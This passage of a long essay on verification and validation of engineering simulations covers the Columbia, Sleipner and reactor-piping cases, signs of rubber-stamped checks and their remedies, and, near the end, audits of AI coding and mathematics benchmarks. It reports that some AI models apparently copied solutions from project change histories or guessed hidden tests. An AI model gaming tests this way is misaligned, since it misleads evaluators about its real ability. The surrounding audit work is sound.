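Both statements were true, but the first described Crater's errors inside its validation domain. There was no evidence that the errors would still be on the safe side for a block 400 times as large. An error can change sign with size, as the reactor cooling tests at different scales had shown. The team needed a test with large foam or a photograph of the wing. It did write on one slide that the flight condition was far outside the test data, but it put this near the bottom and titled the slide with the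 claim that the data indicated conservatism.

Crater did not apply to the wing's leading edge, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite. The engineers had a separate formula for these panels, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would break through. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that a panel would withstand foam at angles up to 21 degrees. They had no test of large foam blocks on these panels to support that judgment.

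Engineers made three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, but the mission's managers, who had the power to act, obtained none. The managers wanted to know whether the images were a mandatory requirement, which the engineers could hardly show without knowing how bad the damage was. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, rather than the usual requirement to prove it safe. On 24 January the managers heard a verbal summary that left out most of the uncertainty, and accepted that the strike did not endanger the flight. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

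In July the investigators fired a 1.67-pound (0.76-kilogram) block of foam from a gas gun at a leading-edge panel from another shuttle, *Atlantis*. The foam hit at about 850 kilometres an hour and punched a hole roughly 41 by 43 centimetres. The test proved that foam could cause such damage, and the size of the hole fitted the other evidence from the wreck.

The foam had hit the leading edge rather than the tiles, so the accident is little evidence of whether Crater had correctly predicted the depth of tile damage. Crater's alarming result was still a reason to get the images. At the board's request, NASA studied whether *Atlantis* could have rescued the crew, and concluded that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if the managers had learned of the damage early enough.

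The board recommended that NASA develop and validate physics-based models of debris damage and set thresholds that would trigger an inspection or repair in orbit. NASA removed the foam ramp that had come loose, and on later flights astronauts inspected the heat shield in space.

### Why only one finding stopped anything

| | Reactor piping | Sleipner A | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had checked | Earthquake stresses in pipes | Stresses in the base | Depth of damage to tiles |
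| What the check showed | Acceptable at first, then a disagreement between two programs | A strong enough wall | Damage deeper than the tile |
| Who could act | NRC | Norwegian Contractors and Statoil | Mission managers |
| What changed before any harm | Five reactors shut | Nothing | Nothing |

Nobody at Sleipner had found a problem to act on, so giving the reviewers more authority would have helped only if they had also checked the shear force. In the reactor and Columbia cases, engineers had a suspicious result but could not yet say how dangerous it was. The NRC could close the reactors in 1979 despite that uncertainty, because the law let it keep them shut until their owners had shown the pipes to be safe. In 2003 NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason to carry on with Columbia's mission.

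The NRC's decision was also easier than NASA's in some respects. The NRC did not pay for the replacement power, and a reactor is safer shut down. NASA's managers had a schedule to keep, and the shuttle had to come down eventually. But they could have taken the warning seriously by asking for photographs, without abandoning the mission.

The reactor case is also less reassuring than the five days make it seem. For months, Duquesne Light had offered explanations that would have closed the matter, and a less persistent inspector might have accepted one. Hendrie told Congress that the NRC was troubled by how long the discovery had taken.

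### What these cases cannot show

All three cases are well known because something went badly wrong or a regulator took drastic action, so they cannot show how often V&V fails. Suppose 1,000 structures are built, 300 of them designed using too coarse a mesh, and the only collapses are three of those 300. An investigator who studies only the collapses finds a coarse mesh every time and may conclude that a coarse mesh usually leads to collapse, although 99 per cent of the structures designed with one are still standing.

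Judging V&V by accidents can also make it look better than it is. Most errors never cause an accident, because the structure has a large safety margin or never meets the load it was designed for. The five reactors had been running with miscalculated earthquake stresses, and without the heavy valves they might have continued to do so for years.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose cases before knowing how those cases turned out. The responses to *Bulletin 79-07* come close to such a sample, because the NRC questioned every plant, not just those with a known problem. Hatton's nine seismic packages and the 13 entries in the first Sandia Fracture Challenge are better samples in this respect than any list of disasters, though both are small and each comes from a single field.

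Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement of the people involved. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who read about an obscure historical conflict rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it had happened. The *Columbia* board found that the same part of the fuel tank had shed foam on at least six earlier flights, all of which landed safely. Those safe landings looked to managers like evidence that foam was harmless, a pattern sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

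Fair criticism should be based on what people could have known at the time. Nobody had fired a large block of foam at a leading-edge panel before the Columbia accident, so the engineers could not have known that it would make a hole, but they did know they were using Crater far outside its data, because they had put this on a slide. The Sleipner designers got no warning from the computer, but they had all the information they needed to calculate the shear force by hand.

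## How V&V becomes a formality, and how to detect it

Rubber-stamping means carrying out checks whose results cannot change the code, the model or the decision. A team can run real tests, describe them accurately and still be rubber-stamping if it would have gone ahead after a failure too. The Sleipner designers had a different problem. They checked the wall, got a wrong answer and believed it. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what the team would have done if the check had failed.

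### From a milestone to a report

Suppose a laboratory has promised its sponsor a validated prediction of the heated wall's temperature by 30 September. Managers call such a promise a milestone, and the sponsor uses it to judge whether the money was well spent. The laboratory sets the date before anyone knows what the checks will find.

The project then pays its own checkers from the same budget as the code's development, and the project manager decides whether to employ them again next year. A checker who finds a serious fault makes trouble for that manager.

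Faults also take time to fix. Suppose that whenever a check fails, finding and fixing the cause takes four weeks, and the schedule leaves no time for repairs. The checkers have planned ten independent checks. Five are routine, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. The other five examine doubtful parts of the physics, each with a 40 per cent chance of failing.

| | Run all ten | Run only the routine five |
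|---|---|---|
| Chance that everything passes | 6% | 77% |
| Average number of failures | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Average time for repairs | 9 weeks | 1 week |

The schedule works only if every check passes. By dropping the five doubtful checks, the manager raises the chance of that from 6 to 77 per cent, but the team will then miss eight-ninths of the failures it could expect to find. The manager may not think of this as cheating, because checks that are likely to fail often involve awkward experiments, poor data or long computer runs, so there is usually a respectable reason to leave them until next year.

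By September the project has passed all five checks and has some good plots. The laboratory delivers the report required for the milestone, and the sponsor records a success. Next year's plan begins with the statement that the team has validated the code.

### Testimony from the weapons laboratories

People who worked in the US weapons laboratories describe parts of this sequence. Rider warns against V&V as a "box checking" exercise that is "simply a prelude to useful work", and against a tendency to reject information that reflects poorly on a code. In an earlier talk, Rider reprints a list of seven "deadly sins" from the three laboratories' first joint V&V workshop in 2001. They include assuming that the code is correct, using only one mesh, choosing special settings for a particular problem, and showing only the results that make the code look good. A matching list of virtues includes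 verifying and validating the same thing. A team that measures the order of accuracy with one set of options and compares with experiment using another has verified one calculation and validated a different one.

Funding for V&V is harder to get than a mandate to do it. Giunta (2010), who managed Sandia's V&V programme at the time, calls V&V "a tough sell" in *Overview of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification, and QMU*. Decision makers expect the codes they have paid for to be correct, so when asked for more money to check them, they may ask what the earlier money bought. They don't care about convergence rates, and Giunta advises offering V&V as support for a result they do care about, such as a cheaper design, with the evidence "tucked away in a report appendix". This is probably good advice for getting V&V funded, but it means the decision maker may never read the part where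 a bad result would appear.

Giunta describes a study from about 2004 in which Sandia analysts simulated how an attack would bend the roof of an underground building. They varied nine uncertain features of the weapon and the building over 150 runs of a shock-wave code, then fitted a statistical model to the results. The study identified the three design features that mattered most and influenced the design of an expensive large-scale test. But the study had little or no formal V&V. The analysts relied on other people's experience with the code and on test problems that were "probably" in its test suite. Giunta says he would now add problems with known answers, comparisons with experiment and a mesh study of the actual building. Nobody pretended to have done these checks, so this wasn't rubber-stamping. But the customer was satisfied without them, which suggests that customers will not always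 demand them.

By about 2007 Sandia was introducing policies that, in Giunta's words, "essentially mandate V&V" on all significant simulation studies. A mandate ensures that teams do something called V&V and can prove they did it. Giunta's slides also report about 1,600 attendances at about 40 training events since August 2007. Attendance is easy to count, but the slides don't report how many designs changed because of a check.

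Complaints about the sponsors suggest the same problem. A list of problems in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12* includes a "focus on contract compliance, not outcomes" in dealings between the laboratories and the government agency that funds them. This is trade-press opinion about the whole relationship, and it does not mention V&V. Stevenson's *A Critical Look at Design, Verification, and Validation of Large Scale Simulations* likewise describes a disconnect between the people who build models and the people who manage them.

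All of this evidence is testimony. Rider and Giunta knew the work firsthand, but both made their living from V&V and had reason to argue for more of it. They describe box-checking, selective reporting and reluctant funding, but neither counted how many projects dropped a check because it might fail. The claim that these problems follow from one another, in the order of the wall example, is an inference.

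One link does have experimental support, from a different field. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For those factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

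The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the checkers. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a simulation, but the vaguer criteria for simulations should make it easier for a checker to please the client who pays them.

### Why honest people go along with it

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, draws on documents and interviews to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its disastrous flight in January 1986. Engineers had accepted warnings one at a time for years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed hot gas would not damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away part of an O-ring. Engineers analysed the damage, judged that enough rubber remained and formally accepted the risk.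 When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

A fitted model had helped them, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes in his appendix to its report. The engineers calculated erosion as proportional to the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to fit the data. Some data points were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half, so the real erosion could easily be double the prediction.

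The same drift can loosen a pass criterion. The plan for the heated wall allowed an error of 12 degrees. Suppose the team accepts an error a fifth over the limit, makes that the new limit, and does the same twice more. No single step looks reckless, but the limit rises to 14.4, then 17.3, then 20.7 degrees, and the 20-degree error that once stopped the work would now pass.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, including those for recording an accepted risk. An inspector who checked only whether they had followed procedure would have found little wrong. Her study is thorough but covers a single disaster, so it shows how normalization can happen but not how often it does.

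In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, tries to explain why auditing spread so quickly through British public life from the 1980s, when its benefits were so hard to demonstrate. He argues that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling the work rather than the work itself, because a system produces documents that an outsider can inspect. The organisation can respond by giving the documents to a small group of specialists and letting everyone else carry on as before, which Power calls decoupling. Or the audit's measures can start to shape the work, so that people do what scores well, which he calls colonization.

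Decoupling and colonization can both happen to V&V. A team that writes its validation report after the designers have frozen the design has decoupled it, and a manager who counts green cells in a PCMM table is on the way to colonization. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Software Quality Assurance Program Implementation at Sandia National Laboratories* (2024), for example, reviews a system of control from outside. Such systems should be reviewed, but a well-run quality programme can still release a code with a wrong formula, as the reactor piping case showed. Power's argument is an interpretation based on documents and cases in fields such as finance, medicine and universities. He did not measure how many audits are empty.

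*Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson's anthropological study of weapons scientists at Livermore in the late 1980s, also describes the nuclear test as a ritual. Designers predicted what a device would do and then found out, in front of their colleagues, whether they were right. A successful test made a junior designer's reputation and gave the scientists a feeling of control over the weapons. But a test could also fail, and the designer could not change the result by rewording the report.

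The laboratories lost this form of proof when testing stopped. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke argue in *Repairing Credibility* (2012) that the laboratories then had to rebuild their standing as experts on the weapons, partly through new programmes and methods of assessment. If so, V&V at the laboratories has two purposes, finding faults in the codes and reassuring outsiders about them. These purposes conflict when a check fails, because revealing a fault undermines the reassurance. Gusterson's book and Sims and Henke's article are systematic research on how these institutions work, but neither was designed to test whether particular V&V checks had changed a code.

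### Signs that a check could not have failed

An outsider can look for signs of rubber-stamping without understanding all the physics. Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, and for each there is a record that should show whether it does.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No check ever fails | The team found and repaired the faults in earlier runs | A log of every run, including abandoned ones |
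| Criteria postdate results | The customer's needs changed | Dated versions of the plan, with the reason for each change |
| Numerical error goes unreported | Nobody asked for it, but the team has estimated it | Results for the same quantity on three meshes |
| Fitted data count as validation | The team uses the word loosely and has separate test data | A list of the data used to set each coefficient |
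| Surprises add no new tests | An existing test already covers the cause | The test suite before and after the surprise |
| Checkers report to the project | The project is too small to have separate staff | A case in which the checkers objected, and what happened next |
| Known defects have no owner | The defects cannot affect this use | A list giving each defect's estimated effect, and who decided to leave it |
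| Scores only rise | The team did the missing work | The new evidence behind each rise |

Missing estimates of numerical error are the easiest sign to look for in published work. In *A Rogue's Gallery of V&V Practice*, Rider (2009) reviewed recent papers from several journals. A paper in *Physics of Fluids* gave no error estimate for either the simulation or the experiment. One in the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* included a three-mesh study in an appendix, but no convergence rate or error estimate. For a simulation of the sun in *Science*, Rider followed the references back to a doctoral thesis and found no verification there either. The article's strongest evidence was that the simulated picture looked like photographs of the sun.

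Rider says that he picked the papers from recent issues and that this was not a comprehensive study. He does not blame the researchers, who were following the accepted practice of their fields. In a field where nobody reports numerical error, readers can infer little about a particular team from a missing error bar, and it is not proof of concealment. But they still don't know how large the error is.

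The word "validation" needs similar care. *Holistic, Hierarchical VVUQ as the Scientific Method for PSAAP* (Ferguson, Rider and Kupresanin, 2023), a guide for university research centres funded by the weapons programme, defines it as assessing physical models after "relevant parameters have been calibrated" and adds that calibration and validation are often similar activities. A careless reader could take this as permission to fit the model to all the data and report the fit as validation. But the guide also recommends breaking large problems into small parts and testing those first, partly because this leaves fewer parameters to adjust at the end.

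A known defect is not a bad sign if somebody has taken responsibility for it. For example, in 1988 the CSAU team estimated the effect of the faulty heat-transfer formula in its reactor code and allowed for it. If the same defect had sat on a list for ten years with no estimate and no one responsible for it, nobody could have said whether the cladding was safe.

Scores that only rise are suspicious because some events ought to lower them. When the designers decide to run the wall hotter than in any test, for example, the PCMM score for validation should fall until somebody tests a wall that hot. The score for code verification should also fall when programmers add a large new feature. Ten years of steadily rising scores may mean that the team has worked hard, but the team may also have carried its old scores over to new uses.

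No single sign proves much, and a small, honest project could show three or four of them. The team's records matter more than the number of signs, because an auditor who has the run log and the dated plan doesn't have to guess whether the checks were a formality. If the team kept neither, the auditor can't rely on the checks, but also can't conclude that anyone behaved badly.

### Forty comparisons and no failures

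Suppose an auditor finds that a project has compared its code with 40 experiments and passed every time. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 15 per cent chance of failing, the chance of no failures would be

0.85⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 per cent. Only about one project in 670 should have such a record.

This makes it very unlikely that all the assumptions are true, but it doesn't show which is false. The next table gives the chance of 40 passes under other assumptions.

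| Assumption | Chance of 40 passes |
|---|---|
| Independent comparisons, each with a 15% chance of failing | 0.15% |
| Independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance | 13% |
| Independent comparisons, each with a 2% chance | 45% |
| A 15% chance, but five groups of eight that pass or fail together | 44% |
| The team reports only the passes | 100% |

The code may be better than the auditor assumed. If each comparison has a 2 per cent chance of failure, the code has about a 45 per cent chance of passing all 40. The comparisons may also be related. If the laboratory ran eight tests on each of five walls, a code that predicts a wall's first test correctly will probably predict the other seven correctly too, so the 40 comparisons provide little more evidence than five independent ones would.

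A loose tolerance can raise the pass rate as much as a better code can. If the code's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8.3 degrees, about 15 per cent of them exceed 12 degrees, but fewer than 2 per cent exceed 20 degrees. Raising the tolerance from 12 to 20 degrees therefore increases the chance of 40 passes out of 40 from 0.15 per cent to about 50 per cent, without any change to the code.

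Or the team may have run 47 comparisons and left out the seven that failed, about the number expected at a 15 per cent failure rate. It might have had good reasons, such as a broken sensor. More often, the team probably repairs each fault as it finds it, reruns the test and reports only the final pass. Repairing and retesting is how development should work, but the auditor needs to see the failures in the log and know whether the team tuned the model to the tests it had failed. If it did, those tests no longer count as validation.

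So the auditor's conclusion depends heavily on the failure rate expected from honest work. If that rate is 15 per cent, 40 passes with no failures are about 670 times as likely from a team that hides its failures as from one that doesn't, but if it is 2 per cent, they are only about twice as likely.

Estimates of that rate are poor. Giunta reports that almost every major V&V study at Sandia had found at least one serious error in the mathematics or the physics. The mildest errors only slowed the code in reaching the right answer, while the worst led it to a wrong answer or none. If "almost every" means 90 per cent, and a study consists of 40 independent checks, each check has about a 5.6 per cent chance of failing. One study in ten would then find no serious errors, and the chance of three such studies in a row from the same group would be one in a thousand. But Giunta does not say how many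 studies there were, and a V&V manager is likely to remember the ones that found errors.

Blind predictions can fail much more often, as they did in the first Sandia Fracture Challenge. Forty genuine blind successes would be very surprising on problems that hard, but not on routine problems for which the code had already proved reliable.

The auditor can examine the checks directly rather than argue about the rate. He or she can use the computer centre's job log to count the comparisons the team ran, then rerun some of them to see whether the reported results are real. A small sample may miss the wrong results, however. If four of the 40 are wrong, rerunning five chosen at random has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and rerunning ten has a 70 per cent chance.

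The auditor can also plant faults. Someone outside the team makes ten changes to copies of the code, each large enough to shift the wall's peak temperature by more than the 12 degrees the decision allows, and the team runs its usual checks on every copy. If the checks catch nine of the ten, a clean record is good evidence that the real code has few faults of that kind, but if they catch only two, it is weak evidence. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and they can't represent physics that nobody has thought of. But the exercise lets the auditor tell whether 40 passes reflect a good code or weak checks, which the passes alone can't show.

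### Remedies

When a project pays its own checkers, the obvious remedy is to pay them from another source. The Gujarat trial supports this, but making checkers separate from the project may not be enough, because ASCI's independent V&V staff still relied on the code teams to carry out its guidelines.

Independent checkers can also lose sight of their purpose. NASA has a separate organisation in West Virginia that independently verifies and validates its software. When NASA suddenly reassigned the organisation's director, NASA Watch's *Sudden Management Change at IVV* (2009) quoted an engineer there who said that the group had spent four years developing a new method based on its own models of spacecraft, and that this had taken time away from finding problems in flight software. The engineer also mentioned critics who thought the group had never justified its $35 million annual budget. This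 is one anonymous person's side of a dispute, and an independent model might find errors that other methods miss. But it does show that separate funding doesn't determine how the checkers use the money.

Checkers who have the power to stop work can act on a bad result. The NRC had that power over the five reactors in 1979, but the engineers who worried about *Columbia* did not. However, stopping a large project is so expensive that checkers may hesitate to do it over anything short of a catastrophe. They may make more use of a smaller power, such as withholding the word "validated" from a report or requiring a named senior manager to sign off on going ahead without a check.

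A journal has a small power of this kind because it can refuse papers. The *Journal of Fluids Engineering* will not consider a numerical paper that "fails to address the task of systematic truncation error testing and accuracy estimation". Rider looked at two papers from this journal. One used three meshes and gave some figures for its accuracy, which he thought far better than most papers elsewhere but still not enough. The other compared its results with a reference solution whose own accuracy nobody had stated. Two papers are too few to show how well the rule works, but they suggest that authors can meet such a rule without fully achieving its purpose.

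Blind predictions are harder to turn into a formality, but the team can still choose an easy quantity to predict. Most of the fracture teams would have looked excellent if they had reported only the force at the first crack. Someone outside the team, preferably the customer, should therefore choose the quantity. Blind prediction also requires an experiment, and where a full-scale one is impossible, the team can make blind predictions of smaller tests lower in the validation hierarchy.

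A public log of misses would stop a project from forgetting its failures, and over several years it would supply the failure rate that the auditor in the last example lacked. Much of the work at the weapons laboratories is secret, so a log there would have to be restricted to people with clearance, including people outside the project. Openness may be getting harder even for unclassified work. Rider described releasing a laboratory's code as "increasingly problematic to virtually unthinkable". More seriously, people will stop reporting misses if managers use the log to punish them. An organisation that starts a log should expect the number of recorded failures to rise at first, and should say so in advance.

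The remaining remedy is to set aside money and time for repairs. For the ten checks from the start of this section, repairs take nine weeks in total on average. If the team repairs one fault at a time, a reserve of eight weeks is enough in about 60 per cent of cases, and 12 weeks is enough in about 85 per cent. With this reserve, the manager has much less reason to drop the doubtful checks, because a failure is less likely to delay the milestone. Somebody outside the project should hold the reserve, or the team will spend it on the first delay of any kind.

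This remedy should probably come first, even though nobody has tested it in a V&V programme. The others mostly increase the number of faults that people find and admit to. Without time for repairs, each one adds to the defects that nobody is responsible for fixing.

Rider proposes a change in attitude rather than money. He wants a team to assume the code is wrong and try to prove it, because failing to find an error after a hard search is stronger evidence than a demonstration that the code works. The argument is sound, but a team under pressure can also claim to have searched hard. The reader can't see how hard the team tried, and planted faults give a way to measure it.

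### Outsiders and urgent work

Critics of independent checking object that outsiders do not know enough about the code. A large code may take years to learn, and the people who understand its weaknesses are usually the ones who wrote it. This objection is strong for some questions. An outsider is unlikely to notice that a PIRT has left out an important process, or that a measured temperature depends on the code it is supposed to test.

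Other questions need much less knowledge. The NRC inspector at Beaver Valley helped expose the mistake in SHOCK 2 by asking persistent questions, not by reading the program. Anyone can ask whether the criteria were set before the results came in, how many runs the log contains, and whether the team has results on three meshes.

For harder questions, a rival team may have knowledge that an outsider lacks. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear weapons, and each can review the other's work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how, after nuclear testing ended, the laboratories also set up approximations to the design competitions that had served them well during the Cold War. Rivals know where to look and have a motive to find problems. But they may share the same training and assumptions, like the developers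 of the piping programs that contained the same summation error. Both laboratories also need the public to trust simulation. A review team would do better with some members from a rival laboratory and some from outside the field.

Criticism also helps only if the people receiving it are willing to listen. In *Valuing Critical Review At Sandia National Laboratories*, Nagel (2016) called for people to seek out criticism and get better at giving and receiving it. Nagel ran the Sandia centre that assesses the safety and security of weapons, so this was an assessor asking for a cultural change that funding cannot provide. Ferguson and colleagues similarly end their technical guide by appealing for kindness in V&V teams, especially towards people from outside the team.

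The other common objection is that checking delays urgent work. It does, and a decision may be due within days. Rider quotes Tim Trucano's answer, "pay me now or pay me later", which is persuasive when an undetected error would have serious consequences, but less so when the calculation is a rough guide that an experiment will soon replace. Giunta adds that V&V is hard to apply to a finished study, so teams that put it off until after the deadline often never do it.

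The amount of checking should therefore depend on how much the code influences the decision and on the consequences of a mistake, as the V&V 40 standard for medical devices requires. When time is short, the team can run the check most likely to overturn the decision and leave the routine ones for later, which is the opposite of what the manager of the wall project did. The team can also give a provisional answer with a wide uncertainty and a review date.

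Sometimes there is no time even for that, and the team should then write "not checked" beside the result. Decision makers can allow for a missing check by choosing a thicker wall or running the heater at lower power, but they have no reason to do so if the report records a pass.

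## Applying the same checks to tests of AI systems

Some AI models stand in for a physics code, as Livermore's neural network did for HYDRA in the fusion forecast. V&V needs only a few changes for these models. It is harder to apply to general AI systems, such as agents that write software, but similar checks have exposed serious faults in several well-known tests of these systems.

### Machine-learned models that replace physics codes

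*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as an example. A conventional code solves equations for flowing ice. Researchers trained a neural network on the code's results to predict the speed of the ice from its thickness and the friction beneath it.

Most of the planning and validation stays the same. The quantity of interest is the glacier's loss of ice by 2100. The team calibrates the unknown friction with measured ice speeds, then validates the network against separate measurements, such as the recent movement of the line where the ice starts to float. A forecast for 2100 is still an extrapolation, and Jakeman and colleagues say there are no reliable methods for estimating the model error when a purely machine-learned model extrapolates.

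Verification changes more, because a physics code has a formal order of accuracy, but for many neural networks no theory predicts how fast the error should fall as the team adds data. There is also no general procedure for enlarging a network as the data grow, and the error often stops falling because training settles on weights that are not the best possible. Some simpler methods do have such a theory, including Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to data, so an ordinary convergence test is feasible for them.

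For the rest, Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests anyway, and training the model several times with different samples of training data, then with different random seeds for the starting weights, to see how much its errors vary. The team can also build a problem with a known answer, much like a manufactured solution. They generate data from a network with random weights and check whether training recovers that network's predictions.

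Suppose the heated-wall code is slow, and the team trains networks on 200 of its runs. For the heater power at which the code predicted 160°C, the networks might give these results:

| What changes between trainings | Five predictions (°C) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 156, 158, 160, 162, 164 | 3.2 |
| Choice of the 200 runs | 148, 154, 160, 166, 172 | 9.5 |

The choice of runs has three times the effect of the seed, so the team should probably run the code more times before it adjusts the training. Because all the networks could share an error, the team also has to compare their predictions with code runs it kept out of the training data.

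None of this would reveal that the real wall reached 180°C, because the networks learned from a code that leaves out the air gap.

Published work often falls short of these standards. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review by McGreivy and Hakim of machine-learning papers on fluid flow. Of 76 papers, 79 per cent based their claim to beat standard methods on a comparison with weak ones. Of 232 abstracts, about 95 per cent reported only positive results.

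### What takes the place of the code

Developers test general AI systems with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Software called a harness gives the system the tasks and tools, then scores its output.

An evaluator runs a benchmark to predict how an AI system will behave in use, much as an engineer runs a simulation code to predict how a wall will behave. The benchmark corresponds to the code and the AI system to the wall, and a misleading score may come from a flaw in the benchmark.

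| Check | Question about a physics code | Question about a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | Does the software solve its equations correctly? | Do the tasks, scoring and harness work as intended? |
| Solution verification | How large is the numerical error in this result? | How much would the score change with another run, similar tasks or a different scoring rule? |
| Validation | How well do predictions agree with experiment? | How well do scores predict results in use? |
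| Calibration | Which data set the coefficients? | Which test items did the system see in training? |

### Checking the tasks and the scoring

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source Python projects. For each task, the AI system reads a description of a fault and changes the code. The changed code must then pass two sets of tests that the system does not see, one for the repair and one for everything that worked before.

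OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flawed tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

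They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task's tests called a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.

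The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hard tasks, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. But the auditors looked only at tasks that a model had often failed, so they were likely to find faults that lower scores and to miss tests that let bad repairs through.

Running the human programmer's own repair, which ought to pass, is an obvious check on each task, much like a manufactured solution, but it is limited. The repair and the tests came from the same piece of work, so the repair will pass even if the tests reject every other correct one. The temperature x(1 − x) had a similar defect as a test of the wall code, since the faulty program also got it right. A better check would use several correct repairs written in different ways, along with some incomplete ones that ought to fail.

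OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks also came from the history of real projects. It then audited those tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

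This audit also counted tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. Such tests may help explain why the best public score was 80.3 per cent, when no system could have scored above 72.6 per cent if all 200 tasks that the agents rejected had been impossible. Some systems may also have guessed what the hidden tests required, or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

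OpenAI has an interest in what these audits find, since tests that reject correct work make its models look worse. However, it publicly reversed its own advice, and its examples are specific enough for others to check.

### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. The problems are divided into four tiers of difficulty, with Tier 4 the hardest. A computer can check the answer to each problem, so scoring is simpler than for software, but the answer on file can be wrong.

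Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Epoch AI also commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12 for the corrected version of June 2026, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

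If 42 per cent of the problems already had errors when the second reviews took place, those reviews caught only about one error in eight. The reviewers may have defined errors more strictly, but planting a few wrong answers among the problems would have shown how many errors they tended to miss.

The errors had a large effect on scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 per cent on Tier 4. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko lists the same model's scores on the corrected benchmark.

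| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems repaired or removed | 128 of 300 | 19 of 50 |
| Score before the correction | 50% | 38% |
| Old score divided by the share of sound problems | 87% | 61% |
| Score after the correction | 82% | 59% |

The third row assumes that the faulty problems were no harder than the rest and that the model was always marked wrong on them. The new scores are close to the values in that row, so the corrections probably explain most of the rise, though the settings of the two runs may have differed.

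Epoch AI found that the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore reasonably good for comparing models' mathematical ability, though it was a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

### How common the faults are

| Benchmark | How the auditors chose items | What counted as broken | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 did not solve them consistently | Tests or descriptions that make correct work fail | At least 16% |
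| SWE-bench Pro | An automated filter flagged them | The same, or tests that pass incomplete work | 27 to 34% |
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review, then human checks | Errors that needed repair or removal | 42% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the audits differ in both selection and definition. All three also examined prominent benchmarks, whose builders had taken unusual care.

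In a wider search, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, unsuitable software environments and faulty scoring. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of tasks. The rate was 13.2 per cent in mathematics and 42.2 per cent in tests of safety and alignment, where answers are often open-ended and another language model scores them.

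The agent also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI systems, the agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had repaired independently. Only 58 per cent of its reports matched one of those repairs, although some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. For this it had records of earlier attempts at the tasks, but in the large survey it read only the task definitions. The 25.7 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate, and the 42.2 per cent figure for safety tests is mainly a reason for people to inspect those tests.

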